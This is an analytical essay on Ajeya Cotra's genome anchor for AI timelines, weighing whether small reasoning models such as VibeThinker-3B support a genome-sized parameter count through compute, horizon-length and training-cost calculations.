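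A high ratio under the human-time convention doesn't always indicate useful thought. If the model writes 2,000 tokens about a question that a person answers in five seconds, its ratio is about 840, nearly three times as high as on the AIME, mainly because it wrote too much. If it writes 100,000 tokens for a task that takes a person 40 hours, its ratio is about 5, lower than for plain text at human speed. To match its AIME ratio over those 40 hours with 50,000-token chains, it would have to write about 10 million tokens. So far, small models have shown high ratios on short problems, whereas Cotra's F is meant to hold for years of subjective time.

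The figures also depend on how long a person takes to solve a problem. The examiners allow twelve minutes per problem, and many contestants leave several unsolved. The ratio for one answer rises to about 1,200 if a specialist needs three minutes, and falls to about 60 if an ordinary graduate needs an hour. Neither change comes close to closing the gap with the anchor.

### The effect on the training formula

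The choice of convention matters less for training than it first appears. The formula multiplies F by the effective horizon length H, which gives the computation for one training example. If an example is one attempt with a reward at the end, that computation is the same however one divides it into seconds.

| | F (FLOP per second) | H | F × H (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 50,000-token attempt, token convention | 5.4 × 10¹⁰ | 3.5 hours | 6.7 × 10¹⁴ |
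| One 50,000-token attempt, human-time convention | 9.3 × 10¹¹ | 12 minutes | 6.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Genome anchor | 10¹⁶ | about 5 years | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

F in the first row is higher than in the previous table because it includes attention. Measuring the attempt's horizon in tokens instead of human time does change its classification, from short to medium. Cotra called horizons of up to 17 minutes short and those from 17 minutes to about a week and a half medium.

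One training example in the genome anchor takes over two billion times as much computation as one of these attempts. If we measure the attempt by the time a human would take, F (computation per second) accounts for a factor of about 11,000 and H (the length of an example) for a factor of about 220,000. Even if a small model used the full 10¹⁶ FLOP per second on an AIME problem, the factor of 220,000 would remain, because the problem takes minutes and the anchor's examples take years.

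Another difficulty is that Cotra made the number of examples depend on the parameter count. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) questions this for models with an unusual ratio of FLOP per forward pass to parameters. The experiments used one set of networks of different widths and another of different depths, all trained to play simple video games. The best size for a given compute budget followed more similar trends in the two sets when the researchers measured size in FLOP per forward pass instead of parameters. They suggest that FLOP per pass may be the better measure when models reuse their parameters to very different degrees.

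If that holds at large scale, a model that spends 10¹⁶ FLOP in a few enormous passes would need far more data than its 750 million parameters suggest, and the anchor would lose much of its advantage. A small reasoning model avoids this problem if each token counts as a separate pass. But the whole chain could also count as a single pass, since only its final answer earns a reward. A 50,000-token chain takes as much computation as one pass of an ordinary model with about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, which is Cotra's central figure for the neural network hypotheses. With α at 0.8, the formula would then require about 11,000 times as many examples as it does for 3 billion parameters. The video game result is too limited to settle which count is right, and it concerned networks trained from scratch, whereas developers start reinforcement learning from a pretrained model.

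### The cost of reinforcement learning attempts

In pretraining, the model learns from text that already exists, but in reinforcement learning it first has to generate the text, including every failed attempt. Xu and colleagues don't give the figures for VibeThinker-3B, so the following example uses assumed numbers.

Suppose a 3-billion-parameter model trains on 25,000 problems and goes through the whole set five times, making eight attempts at each problem on every pass, for a total of one million attempts. If each attempt is 50,000 tokens long, generating it takes 6.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Learning from it takes three times as much, so each attempt uses about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, and the million attempts use about 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

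For pretraining, the usual rule gives

6 × (3 × 10⁹ parameters) × (1.8 × 10¹³ tokens) = 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The 18 trillion tokens are inferred from the pretraining figure that Liu and colleagues give for Qwen2.5-7B, which is from the same family as VibeThinker's starting model. On that estimate, reinforcement learning adds less than 1% to the compute used in pretraining. It would take 120 million such attempts to double that compute.

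Each attempt uses a lot of compute for what the model learns from it. The 2.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for one attempt is enough to pretrain on about 150,000 tokens, each of which gives the model something to predict. The attempt ends in a single reward that carries at most one bit of information, or about half a bit if the model succeeds once in eight attempts. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that the move to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

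A few bits can bring out a great deal of existing ability, as in the experiment that trained only 13 numbers, so fewer bits don't imply proportionally less improvement. If reinforcement learning needed a constant multiple of pretraining's compute for the same gain at every level, that alone wouldn't make its returns diminish faster.

Ord makes a separate argument about diminishing returns in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* Using benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models, he finds that reinforcement learning compute typically has to grow 10,000-fold to give the same gain as a 100-fold increase in inference compute. If the increase in reinforcement learning needed were also the square of the increase in inference at smaller scales, matching the gain from 32 times as much inference would take about 1,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Our example would then need a billion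 attempts and eight times as much compute as pretraining. On this view, developers will get most further gains by letting models write more, which would raise computation per human second towards the anchor.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that data on how reinforcement learning scales are limited and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. VibeThinker-1.5B supports the second point, since it matched DeepSeek R1's AIME scores ten months later with far fewer parameters. Ord's ratio also comes from one company's large models, so it is a weak guide to models with 3 billion parameters.

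### Whether a late reward lengthens the horizon

If a model gets feedback only at the end of a 50,000-token chain, the natural reading is that Cotra's effective horizon is the whole chain. The horizon could be longer, because one success or failure is noisy evidence, or shorter, because the model has already learned most of what it needs from denser feedback.

The best direct measurement comes from a toy task in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, in which a network learned to recognise handwritten digits while the researchers varied how far ahead the training algorithm looked for rewards. The number of samples needed was not simply proportional to the horizon h. It had the form

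samples = a + b × h

where a is what the task would require if each reward came immediately. Suppose a is 1,000 and b is 1. Increasing the horizon tenfold, from 10 steps to 100, raises the requirement only from 1,010 to 1,100. Increasing it from 10,000 steps to 100,000 raises it from 11,000 to 101,000, which is almost proportional. The researchers don't know whether realistic tasks ever reach the proportional range. If they don't, Cotra's formula overstates the cost of long horizons.

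But the digit task was easy in other ways. Its steps were independent, and the researchers didn't study rare rewards or the need to explore before finding any. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, an online discussion of the result, notes that accounting for rare rewards might raise compute requirements again. The digit-task paper also found that a network of a given size had to train about 2,000 times longer on the video game Dota 2 than on the digit task with immediate rewards, so tasks can differ greatly in how much training they need.

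Long reasoning is hard to learn because rewards are rare. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes a search barrier in which the number of possible reasoning chains grows exponentially with their length, so a model that starts out unable to solve a problem is unlikely ever to earn a reward. According to the paper, it remains unclear when a reward for the final answer is enough. Pretraining and distillation get small models past this barrier by giving them some successes to learn from.

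A longer chain of reasoning can also make a task easier. *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?* points this out about models that work through a mathematics problem before answering. Length is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and the token convention would penalize a model for reasoning carefully.

Developers can also provide feedback earlier. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) breaks problems the model rarely solves into chains of sub-questions with checkable answers, then rewards the model for the part of the chain it gets right. If a 50,000-token solution had five evenly spaced sub-answers, each reward would cover 10,000 tokens and the horizon might fall to a fifth. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) instead uses a model to judge progress during an attempt, and reports that training reaches a given success rate in fewer steps than with a reward only at the end. This reduces the number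 of attempts needed but adds the verifier's computation.

Cotra anticipated several of these methods in 2020. She suggested that imitating experts could replace distant rewards with immediate ones, as distillation does for a small reasoning model. She also suggested that a model could learn short steps of reasoning, combine them into a long computation, and then learn to imitate the result. VibeThinker-3B's self-distillation is a limited version of this, in which the model trains on correct chains from its own earlier stages.

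She also considered how to average over skills with different horizons. In her toy example, N examples have a horizon of one step and M examples have a horizon of 10,000, so the effective horizon is

(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

In the training run assumed above, 18 trillion pretraining tokens have a horizon of one token each, and a million attempts have a horizon of 50,000 tokens each. The average is 1.003 tokens, so by this calculation the late rewards hardly lengthen the horizon, because nearly all the examples come from pretraining. If long attempts had to make up 1% of the examples, the average would be about 500 tokens, or two minutes at four tokens per second.

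Both figures are very far from the genome anchor's 5 subjective years. Cotra found that the average horizon depends heavily on how well skills learned at short horizons transfer to long ones. In one of her models, a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to about 32 years. The average horizon is 4.4 years if that share is 20% and 15 minutes if it is 80%.

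The formula may not apply to reinforcement learning. Cotra fitted K and α mainly to models whose performance improves smoothly with data and size. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that scaling laws don't exist for arbitrary reinforcement learning environments. Its predictions of models' scores were accurate on a variant of the Elo rating used in chess but not on average reward, so even where a trend exists, the success of an extrapolation can depend on how performance is measured.

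METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task a trained model can complete, differs from H, Cotra's effective horizon. Astral Codex Ten treats the two as closely related and argues that transformative AI probably doesn't need a horizon of years, since most human projects are shorter or divide into shorter parts. But a model can learn to do a week-long project from feedback on much shorter pieces. That model would have a long time horizon and a short effective horizon. The reverse is also possible, if the value of a brief decision becomes clear only years later.

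### Teachers, failed attempts and verifiers

People disagree about which computation belongs in a small model's total. The next table adds the disputed entries to the assumed training run. The teacher that writes the examples is assumed to be the size of DeepSeek R1, since Xu and colleagues don't name VibeThinker-3B's teachers. Every chain is assumed to have 50,000 tokens, which is probably longer than average, so the entries that depend on length are likely too high.

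| Entry | Assumption | FLOP | Share of the student's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's pretraining | 3B parameters, 18 trillion tokens | 3.2 × 10²³ | 100% |
| Student's imitation training | 1 million chains, five passes | 1.0 × 10²² | 3% |
| Student's reinforcement learning | 1 million attempts | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 0.8% |
| Teacher writing the chains used | 1 million chains, 37B active parameters | 3.7 × 10²¹ | 1% |
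| Teacher writing chains later discarded | Three for each chain used | 1.1 × 10²² | 3% |
| Verifier | 72B parameters, reads every attempt once | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 2% |
| Teacher's pretraining | 37B active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | about 1,000% |

The total should include failed attempts. Under GRPO, the model learns what to avoid from wrong attempts in groups that also contain correct ones, and the developer can't know in advance which attempts will succeed. If a quarter of attempts are correct, counting only those would understate the compute for reinforcement learning by a factor of four. Screening problems in advance, as Xu and colleagues do, adds attempts that the model never learns from. Testing 100,000 candidates eight times each would use about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for generating the answers alone. When a user asks for 32 attempts and a vote, the model has to generate all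 32, so they all count towards the ratio of 10,000.

The verifier's share of the compute depends mostly on what it reads. A program that compares final answers uses almost no compute, and VibeThinker-3B's mathematics training relied mainly on final answers. A 72-billion-parameter model that read every attempt in full would use nearly three times as much compute as the student's reinforcement learning. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* concludes that it is usually inefficient, at least when training from scratch, to train a model that takes much less compute to run than its environment. A large verifier is a compute-heavy environment in this sense. With the 72-billion-parameter verifier, doubling the student's size would raise the combined compute for reinforcement learning and verification by only about a quarter. A developer who needs such a verifier therefore has little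 reason to keep the student small during training, though a small model would still take less compute to use afterwards.

Including the teacher's pretraining makes the total about eleven times as large, while the other disputed entries together add less than a tenth. One compromise is to divide the teacher's pretraining compute among all the teacher's uses. If the student accounts for 1% of that use, the student's share is 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 10% of the compute used for its own pretraining.

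There is a reasonable case for leaving out the teacher model's compute. The teacher's chains of thought are text from an outside source, like the human writing used in pretraining, and nobody counts the brain activity of the people who wrote that text as part of a language model's compute. Similarly, Cotra's estimates don't count the thinking of parents and schoolteachers as part of a human child's compute.

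Unlike a transformative teacher, the human text already exists. Cotra was forecasting how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and the first one can't be distilled from a teacher that good, because the teacher would itself be the first. That forecast should therefore count the teacher's training in full, along with its size. R1 has 671 billion parameters, about 900 times the genome figure. If a student instead learns from a weaker teacher that already exists and surpasses it through its own reinforcement learning, only the teacher's chains or a share of its training need count.

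The teacher's compute doesn't matter to the question of how much ability can fit into 750 million parameters. A student that solves a problem without help has the necessary method in its own parameters, wherever that method came from. The genome anchor combines this question of capacity with one about search, because it assumes that researchers could find the right 750 million numbers using about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Distilled models provide much weaker evidence about search than about capacity, since a larger model has already done much of the search.

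## Whether the results support a genome-sized parameter count

VibeThinker-3B has four times as many parameters as the genome anchor allows. Cotra's neural network hypotheses put the number at 3 × 10¹⁴, 100,000 times more than VibeThinker-3B has, so on a logarithmic scale the model is much closer to the genome anchor than to those hypotheses. In early 2025 the best open model on competition mathematics had 671 billion parameters, and by June 2026 a model with 3 billion did as well. The argument for the anchor is that if people overestimated how many parameters mathematics needs by a factor of hundreds, they may also have overestimated how many a transformative model needs.

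Even on a generous reading, the results don't yet support a genome-sized parameter count. VibeThinker-3B ties on the AIME with a model 224 times its size, and VibeThinker-1.5B beat one 447 times its size. Dividing 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters by those ratios leaves between 0.7 and 1.3 trillion, roughly 900 to 1,800 times the genome figure. Reaching the genome figure from 3 × 10¹⁴ would take a 400,000-fold reduction. If transformative abilities compress as well as competition mathematics, the results are a reason to doubt Cotra's largest parameter counts.

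### Bytes, bits and parameters

How close a small model comes to the genome in size also depends on the unit. The genome's 3.1 billion base pairs hold about 7.75 × 10⁸ bytes, which Cotra rounds to 750 million. She allows one parameter per byte, but this is only a convention. A parameter usually takes two bytes on disk, and experiments with invented biographies suggest that it can store about two bits of factual knowledge.

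| Basis of comparison | Genome | 3-billion-parameter model | Model as a multiple of the genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter per byte, as in Cotra's report | 7.75 × 10⁸ parameters | 3 × 10⁹ parameters | 3.9 |
| File size at 16 bits per parameter | 7.75 × 10⁸ bytes | 6 × 10⁹ bytes | 7.7 |
| File size at 4 bits per parameter | 7.75 × 10⁸ bytes | 1.5 × 10⁹ bytes | 1.9 |
| Knowledge at 2 bits per parameter | 7.75 × 10⁸ bytes | 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes | 0.97 |

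The near-perfect match in the last row is a coincidence. It arises because a base pair and a parameter are both counted as two bits, but the two figures measure different things. Two bits is the most a base pair can record, whether or not the body uses that information. The figure for parameters describes how well a model memorises random facts, and it may not apply to skills. If it did apply, a model with the anchor's 750 million parameters would hold only a quarter as much information as the genome.

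It is also unclear how much of the genome to count. Cotra notes that a more careful estimate would consider what fraction of it is devoted to brain development. If the fraction were a tenth, the anchor would fall to about 78 million parameters, and VibeThinker-3B would have nearly 40 times as many. But a genome does nothing without a cell and a womb, so some of the information needed to build a brain may lie outside the DNA.

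Cotra's formula calls for the first row, because P is the number of values that training has to find, regardless of how much disk space they take. All four ratios are small compared with the factor of 1,000 in either direction that she allowed for uncertainty in P, so the choice of unit can't settle the argument.

### Competition problems and transformative work

The tasks on which small models match large ones are short, self-contained and easy to check. Cotra's forecast instead concerned a model that, if trained in 2020, would have made the economy grow ten times faster and double by about 2024. She thought it would have to automate a large share of jobs almost at once or speed up research far more than tenfold. Either seemed to require a model that learns unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person does. She expected developers to build such a model by meta-learning, in which ordinary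 training produces a model that has its own, better way of learning. AIME scores are almost no evidence of how efficiently a model learns unfamiliar skills.

The result is also about as likely if the anchor is false. Models with fewer than a trillion parameters could already solve AIME problems, so someone who thinks that transformative AI needs 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters has no reason to think that the AIME does. Suppose the success of a 3-billion-parameter model was 90% likely if the genome anchor is right and 60% likely if it is wrong. Bayes' rule would then raise Cotra's 10% weight on the anchor to

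(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.14

or 14%. The two likelihoods are only illustrative, but they would have to differ much more to make the anchor probable.

A defender could reply that checkable work may be enough to transform the economy. Cotra thought that models trained on short tasks could automate more than 5% of economically valuable labour or make it much more efficient, and her examples included programming, customer service and research assistance. Mathematics and programming are also a large part of AI research, so automating them might speed up the rest. This is a good reason to take small models seriously, but it gives the genome anchor only limited support, because the anchor assumes that training must include tasks whose results take years to judge. If AI becomes transformative through short tasks, the anchor is wrong about the horizon length, H, even if its parameter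 count, P, is about right.

VibeThinker-3B's weakness on science questions counts against the anchor less than it might seem to, because people learn chemistry from teachers and books rather than inheriting it through the genome. A better test would give a small model a textbook on a subject absent from its training and compare its progress with a student's. If the model learned as quickly as the student, that would be much stronger evidence for the anchor than any AIME score.

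### What the small model inherited

VibeThinker-3B learned from chains of thought that stronger models wrote, so its success doesn't show that a search over small models alone could have found the same methods. But the genome resembles such a model in that it also stores the results of a much larger search in compact form. Cotra estimated the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons at about 10⁴¹ FLOP, and the resulting genome fits in 750 megabytes.

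But the comparison doesn't support the anchor's estimate of how much compute the search would need, about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which is some 30 million times less than evolution used. Epoch AI attributes the difference to gradients, which show how to adjust each parameter during training. Evolution had nothing like them, so the anchor assumes that training can search much more efficiently. Distillation can't test this assumption for small models.

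The training run assumed earlier for a 3-billion-parameter model comes to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even counting the full pretraining of a teacher the size of DeepSeek R1. That is nearly a billion times less than the anchor allows, so the amount of computation is not the problem. A fairer test of a genome-sized parameter count would train a model of about 750 million parameters with no text or rewards from larger models, and see how well it reasoned. Reinforcement learning without a teacher improved the mathematics of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but nobody has used it to bring a model that small close to VibeThinker-3B's level.

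### A learner or an educated adult

A more basic objection is that the genome doesn't correspond to a trained model. It specifies a brain that can learn, and the brain stores what it learns in its synapses over a lifetime. In a comment on Cotra's draft, Steven Byrnes argued that the genome is therefore more like a network's architecture and training procedure, and the synapses more like its trained parameters.

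| In biology | Cotra's analogy | Byrnes's analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Trained parameters | Architecture, learning algorithm and their settings |
| Synapses of an adult | The model's internal state as it runs | Trained parameters |
| One lifetime | One training example | One whole training run |
| Many generations | One whole training run | Repeated runs to find good settings |

On Byrnes's analogy, VibeThinker-3B's parameters should be compared with the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, which outnumber them by at least 30,000 to one. The model's success then would not be evidence about the genome. The analogy also implies a much lower training requirement. Byrnes guessed that researchers would need 10 to 100 runs to find good settings. Cotra put the computation of one human lifetime at about 10²⁴ FLOP, so 100 such runs would take about 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 30 million times less than the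 genome anchor. This estimate doesn't allow for human designs being less efficient than brains, and Byrnes called his own analogy imperfect.

Long reasoning gives Cotra's side a possible reply. A model behaves differently after reading its own earlier work, even though its parameters do not change, so the parameters could be the learner and the context could store what it has learned. Byrnes doubted that this could work because networks usually hold less information in their running state than in their parameters. This is true of VibeThinker-3B, which has 6 GB of parameters and 1.8 GB of cache after 50,000 tokens. By contrast, a human brain has more than 100,000 synapses for every byte of the genome.

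The cache grows with the text, however. If a model with VibeThinker-3B's design kept everything a person could read in 32 years of continuous reading at four tokens a second, it would store 4 billion tokens in a cache of about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or roughly one byte per synapse. Each new token would attend to an average of 2 billion earlier ones, so the model would need about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per subjective second. Cotra's central estimates are 10¹⁵ for the brain and 10¹⁶ for the anchor. A small transformer with a lifetime of context would therefore have few parameters, a very large internal state and computation per second within a factor of about four of the anchor's, without the exotic architecture that Cotra expected.

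That calculation shows only that the literal version of the anchor is less strange than it looked in 2020. Nobody has shown that such a model would learn anything useful from so much text. The context would be 60,000 times longer than VibeThinker-3B's training window, and models already make more mistakes as context grows, even at much shorter lengths. A model could also store the text without learning from it. A chain of 50,000 tokens holds at most about 100 kilobytes of information, and the model worked out most of that from what it already knew.

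Pretraining stores both today's small models' ability to learn and what they have learned in the same parameters. This could support the anchor, since the ability to learn might need fewer than 3 billion parameters on its own. But the starting model for VibeThinker-3B was probably trained on around 18 trillion tokens, or some 4,500 lifetimes of reading. Cotra wanted a transformative model to be able to learn from about as much experience as a person gets, and a model that needed thousands of lifetimes of reading hasn't demonstrated that. This seems to me the most serious weakness in using small reasoning models as evidence for the anchor.

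### How much a fourfold difference matters

If a transformative model needed 3 billion parameters instead of 750 million, the forecast would barely change. In Cotra's formula, training computation is proportional to F × H × P^α. With α at 0.8, quadrupling P multiplies training computation by 4^0.8, or about 3.

The exponent α is uncertain. In a comment on *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, Jacob Hilton points out that later experiments imply an α of about 1, meaning that the data needed grow in proportion to the model. A model 100,000 times larger than those of the day would then require ten times as much training computation as it would under Cotra's exponent of 0.8. In reply, nostalgebraist says that Cotra had allowed for a wide range of exponents, including 1 and above. The issue matters least for the genome anchor,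 because its parameter count is close to those of the models Cotra used to fit the trend, so she had to extrapolate little.

The next table compares the effects of changing P, H and F one at a time. It converts these effects into dates using the 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute that Astral Codex Ten takes from Epoch's data. Effective compute is the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it.

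| Change to the genome anchor | Effect on training computation | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| P from 7.5 × 10⁸ to 3 × 10⁹, α = 0.8 | 3 times more | 0.5 years later |
| The same with α = 1 | 4 times more | 0.6 years later |
| P 1,000 times larger, α = 0.8 | 250 times more | 2.3 years later |
| H from 5 years to 1 month | 60 times less | 1.7 years earlier |
| H from 5 years to 1 hour | 44,000 times less | 4.5 years earlier |
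| F from 10¹⁶ to 9.3 × 10¹¹, as in one 50,000-token AIME answer | 11,000 times less | 3.9 years earlier |

If effective compute grew only 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra's model implied, each shift would take nearly twice as long. At either growth rate, the fourfold difference in parameters moves the date by no more than about a year. Shortening the horizon from years to an hour matters far more, and small reasoning models provide little evidence about whether that is possible for transformative work.

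The constant K, which helps turn P into a number of training examples, also matters more than the fourfold difference. In a worked example about learning new video games, Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With those values, the genome anchor comes to about 3.4 × 10³⁴ FLOP, ten times her median. She derived the median from probability distributions, so a single pair of constants need not reproduce it, but the gap shows how imprecise the figure is.

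It also weakens her argument from the mouse genome, in which she treated the lack of a $2.25 million model that learns new video games as evidence against the anchor. That price assumes one training example per parameter. Her estimate for an ordinary network learning the same games used the constants above, which would require about 28 examples per parameter at genome size. With those constants, the genome-sized model would take 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and cost about $77 million at her price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. She estimated that the ordinary network would cost $200 million, and was not surprised that nobody had spent that much on a result with little commercial value. The same explanation applies, though less strongly, to a $77 million model.

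Accepting or rejecting the genome anchor has little effect on the overall forecast. The anchor's median of 3 × 10³³ FLOP lies in the middle of Cotra's six hypotheses, which run from 10²⁸ for the lifetime anchor to 10⁴¹ for the evolution anchor. It is a tenth of the 3 × 10³⁴ median for an ordinary neural network with a medium horizon. Moving all one's confidence between these two hypotheses would change the expected date by about a year at recent rates of growth.

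### How forecasters judge the framework now

Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the 2020 post that introduced her report, that the numbers were "very much in flux". In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) reported that her median forecast for transformative AI had moved from about 2050 to about 2040. She had originally estimated a 15% chance of it by 2036. Tom Davidson published a revised model in 2023 that allowed for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

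Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten blames the late dates mainly on underestimated algorithmic progress. He relies on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared the assumptions in Davidson's model with Epoch's data. Cotra and Davidson had been close on how fast spending would rise and how fast computation would get cheaper. When corrected with Epoch's data, including the faster algorithmic progress, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030.

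Cotra based her rate of progress mostly on one study of image classifiers, which measured how much less computation later models needed to match a 2012 network. Alexander explains that progress on such an easy task is slow because researchers have already found most of the improvements. Cotra then lowered the rate further, arguing that researchers can optimise directly for a benchmark but not for a transformative task that no model can yet do. That adjustment has held up poorly, but her reasoning still applies to small reasoning models. Developers optimise directly for competition mathematics, so progress there may overstate progress on work that has no answer key.

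For the genome anchor, Cotra assumed that the training requirement would halve every three years and could fall by at most a factor of about 1,000 by 2100. At the threefold annual improvement that Alexander cites, six years would reduce it about 730-fold, to 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is nearly the full reduction Cotra allowed by 2100. This calculation assumes that the rate for current language models also applies to a design that nobody has built.

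Critics have called the framework both too vague and too confident. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) notes that the combined estimate of training computation spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and doubts that it should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. Marius Hobbhahn, whom Alexander quotes, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress. Both criticisms seem right, because the estimate of how much computation a transformative model needs was very wide, but the estimate of when developers could afford it was too narrow. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median.

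Karnofsky defends a more modest use of the method. He agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of it, but he values it for setting limits on the date, as he argues in his Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. On this view, it matters little whether the genome's 750 million bytes are the right parameter count, as long as the whole set of anchors covers the plausible range.

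Besides leaving out test-time compute, the framework fixes the size of a transformative model in advance, as nostalgebraist points out. It then forecasts when developers will be able to afford to train a model of that size, however capable smaller models become in the meantime. The forecast can therefore account for better training at a fixed size only as algorithmic progress. Most of what VibeThinker-3B achieved came from better training, since older models with the same number of parameters scored far lower. Its results are better evidence that Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress than that a transformative model needs only as many parameters as the genome has bytes.
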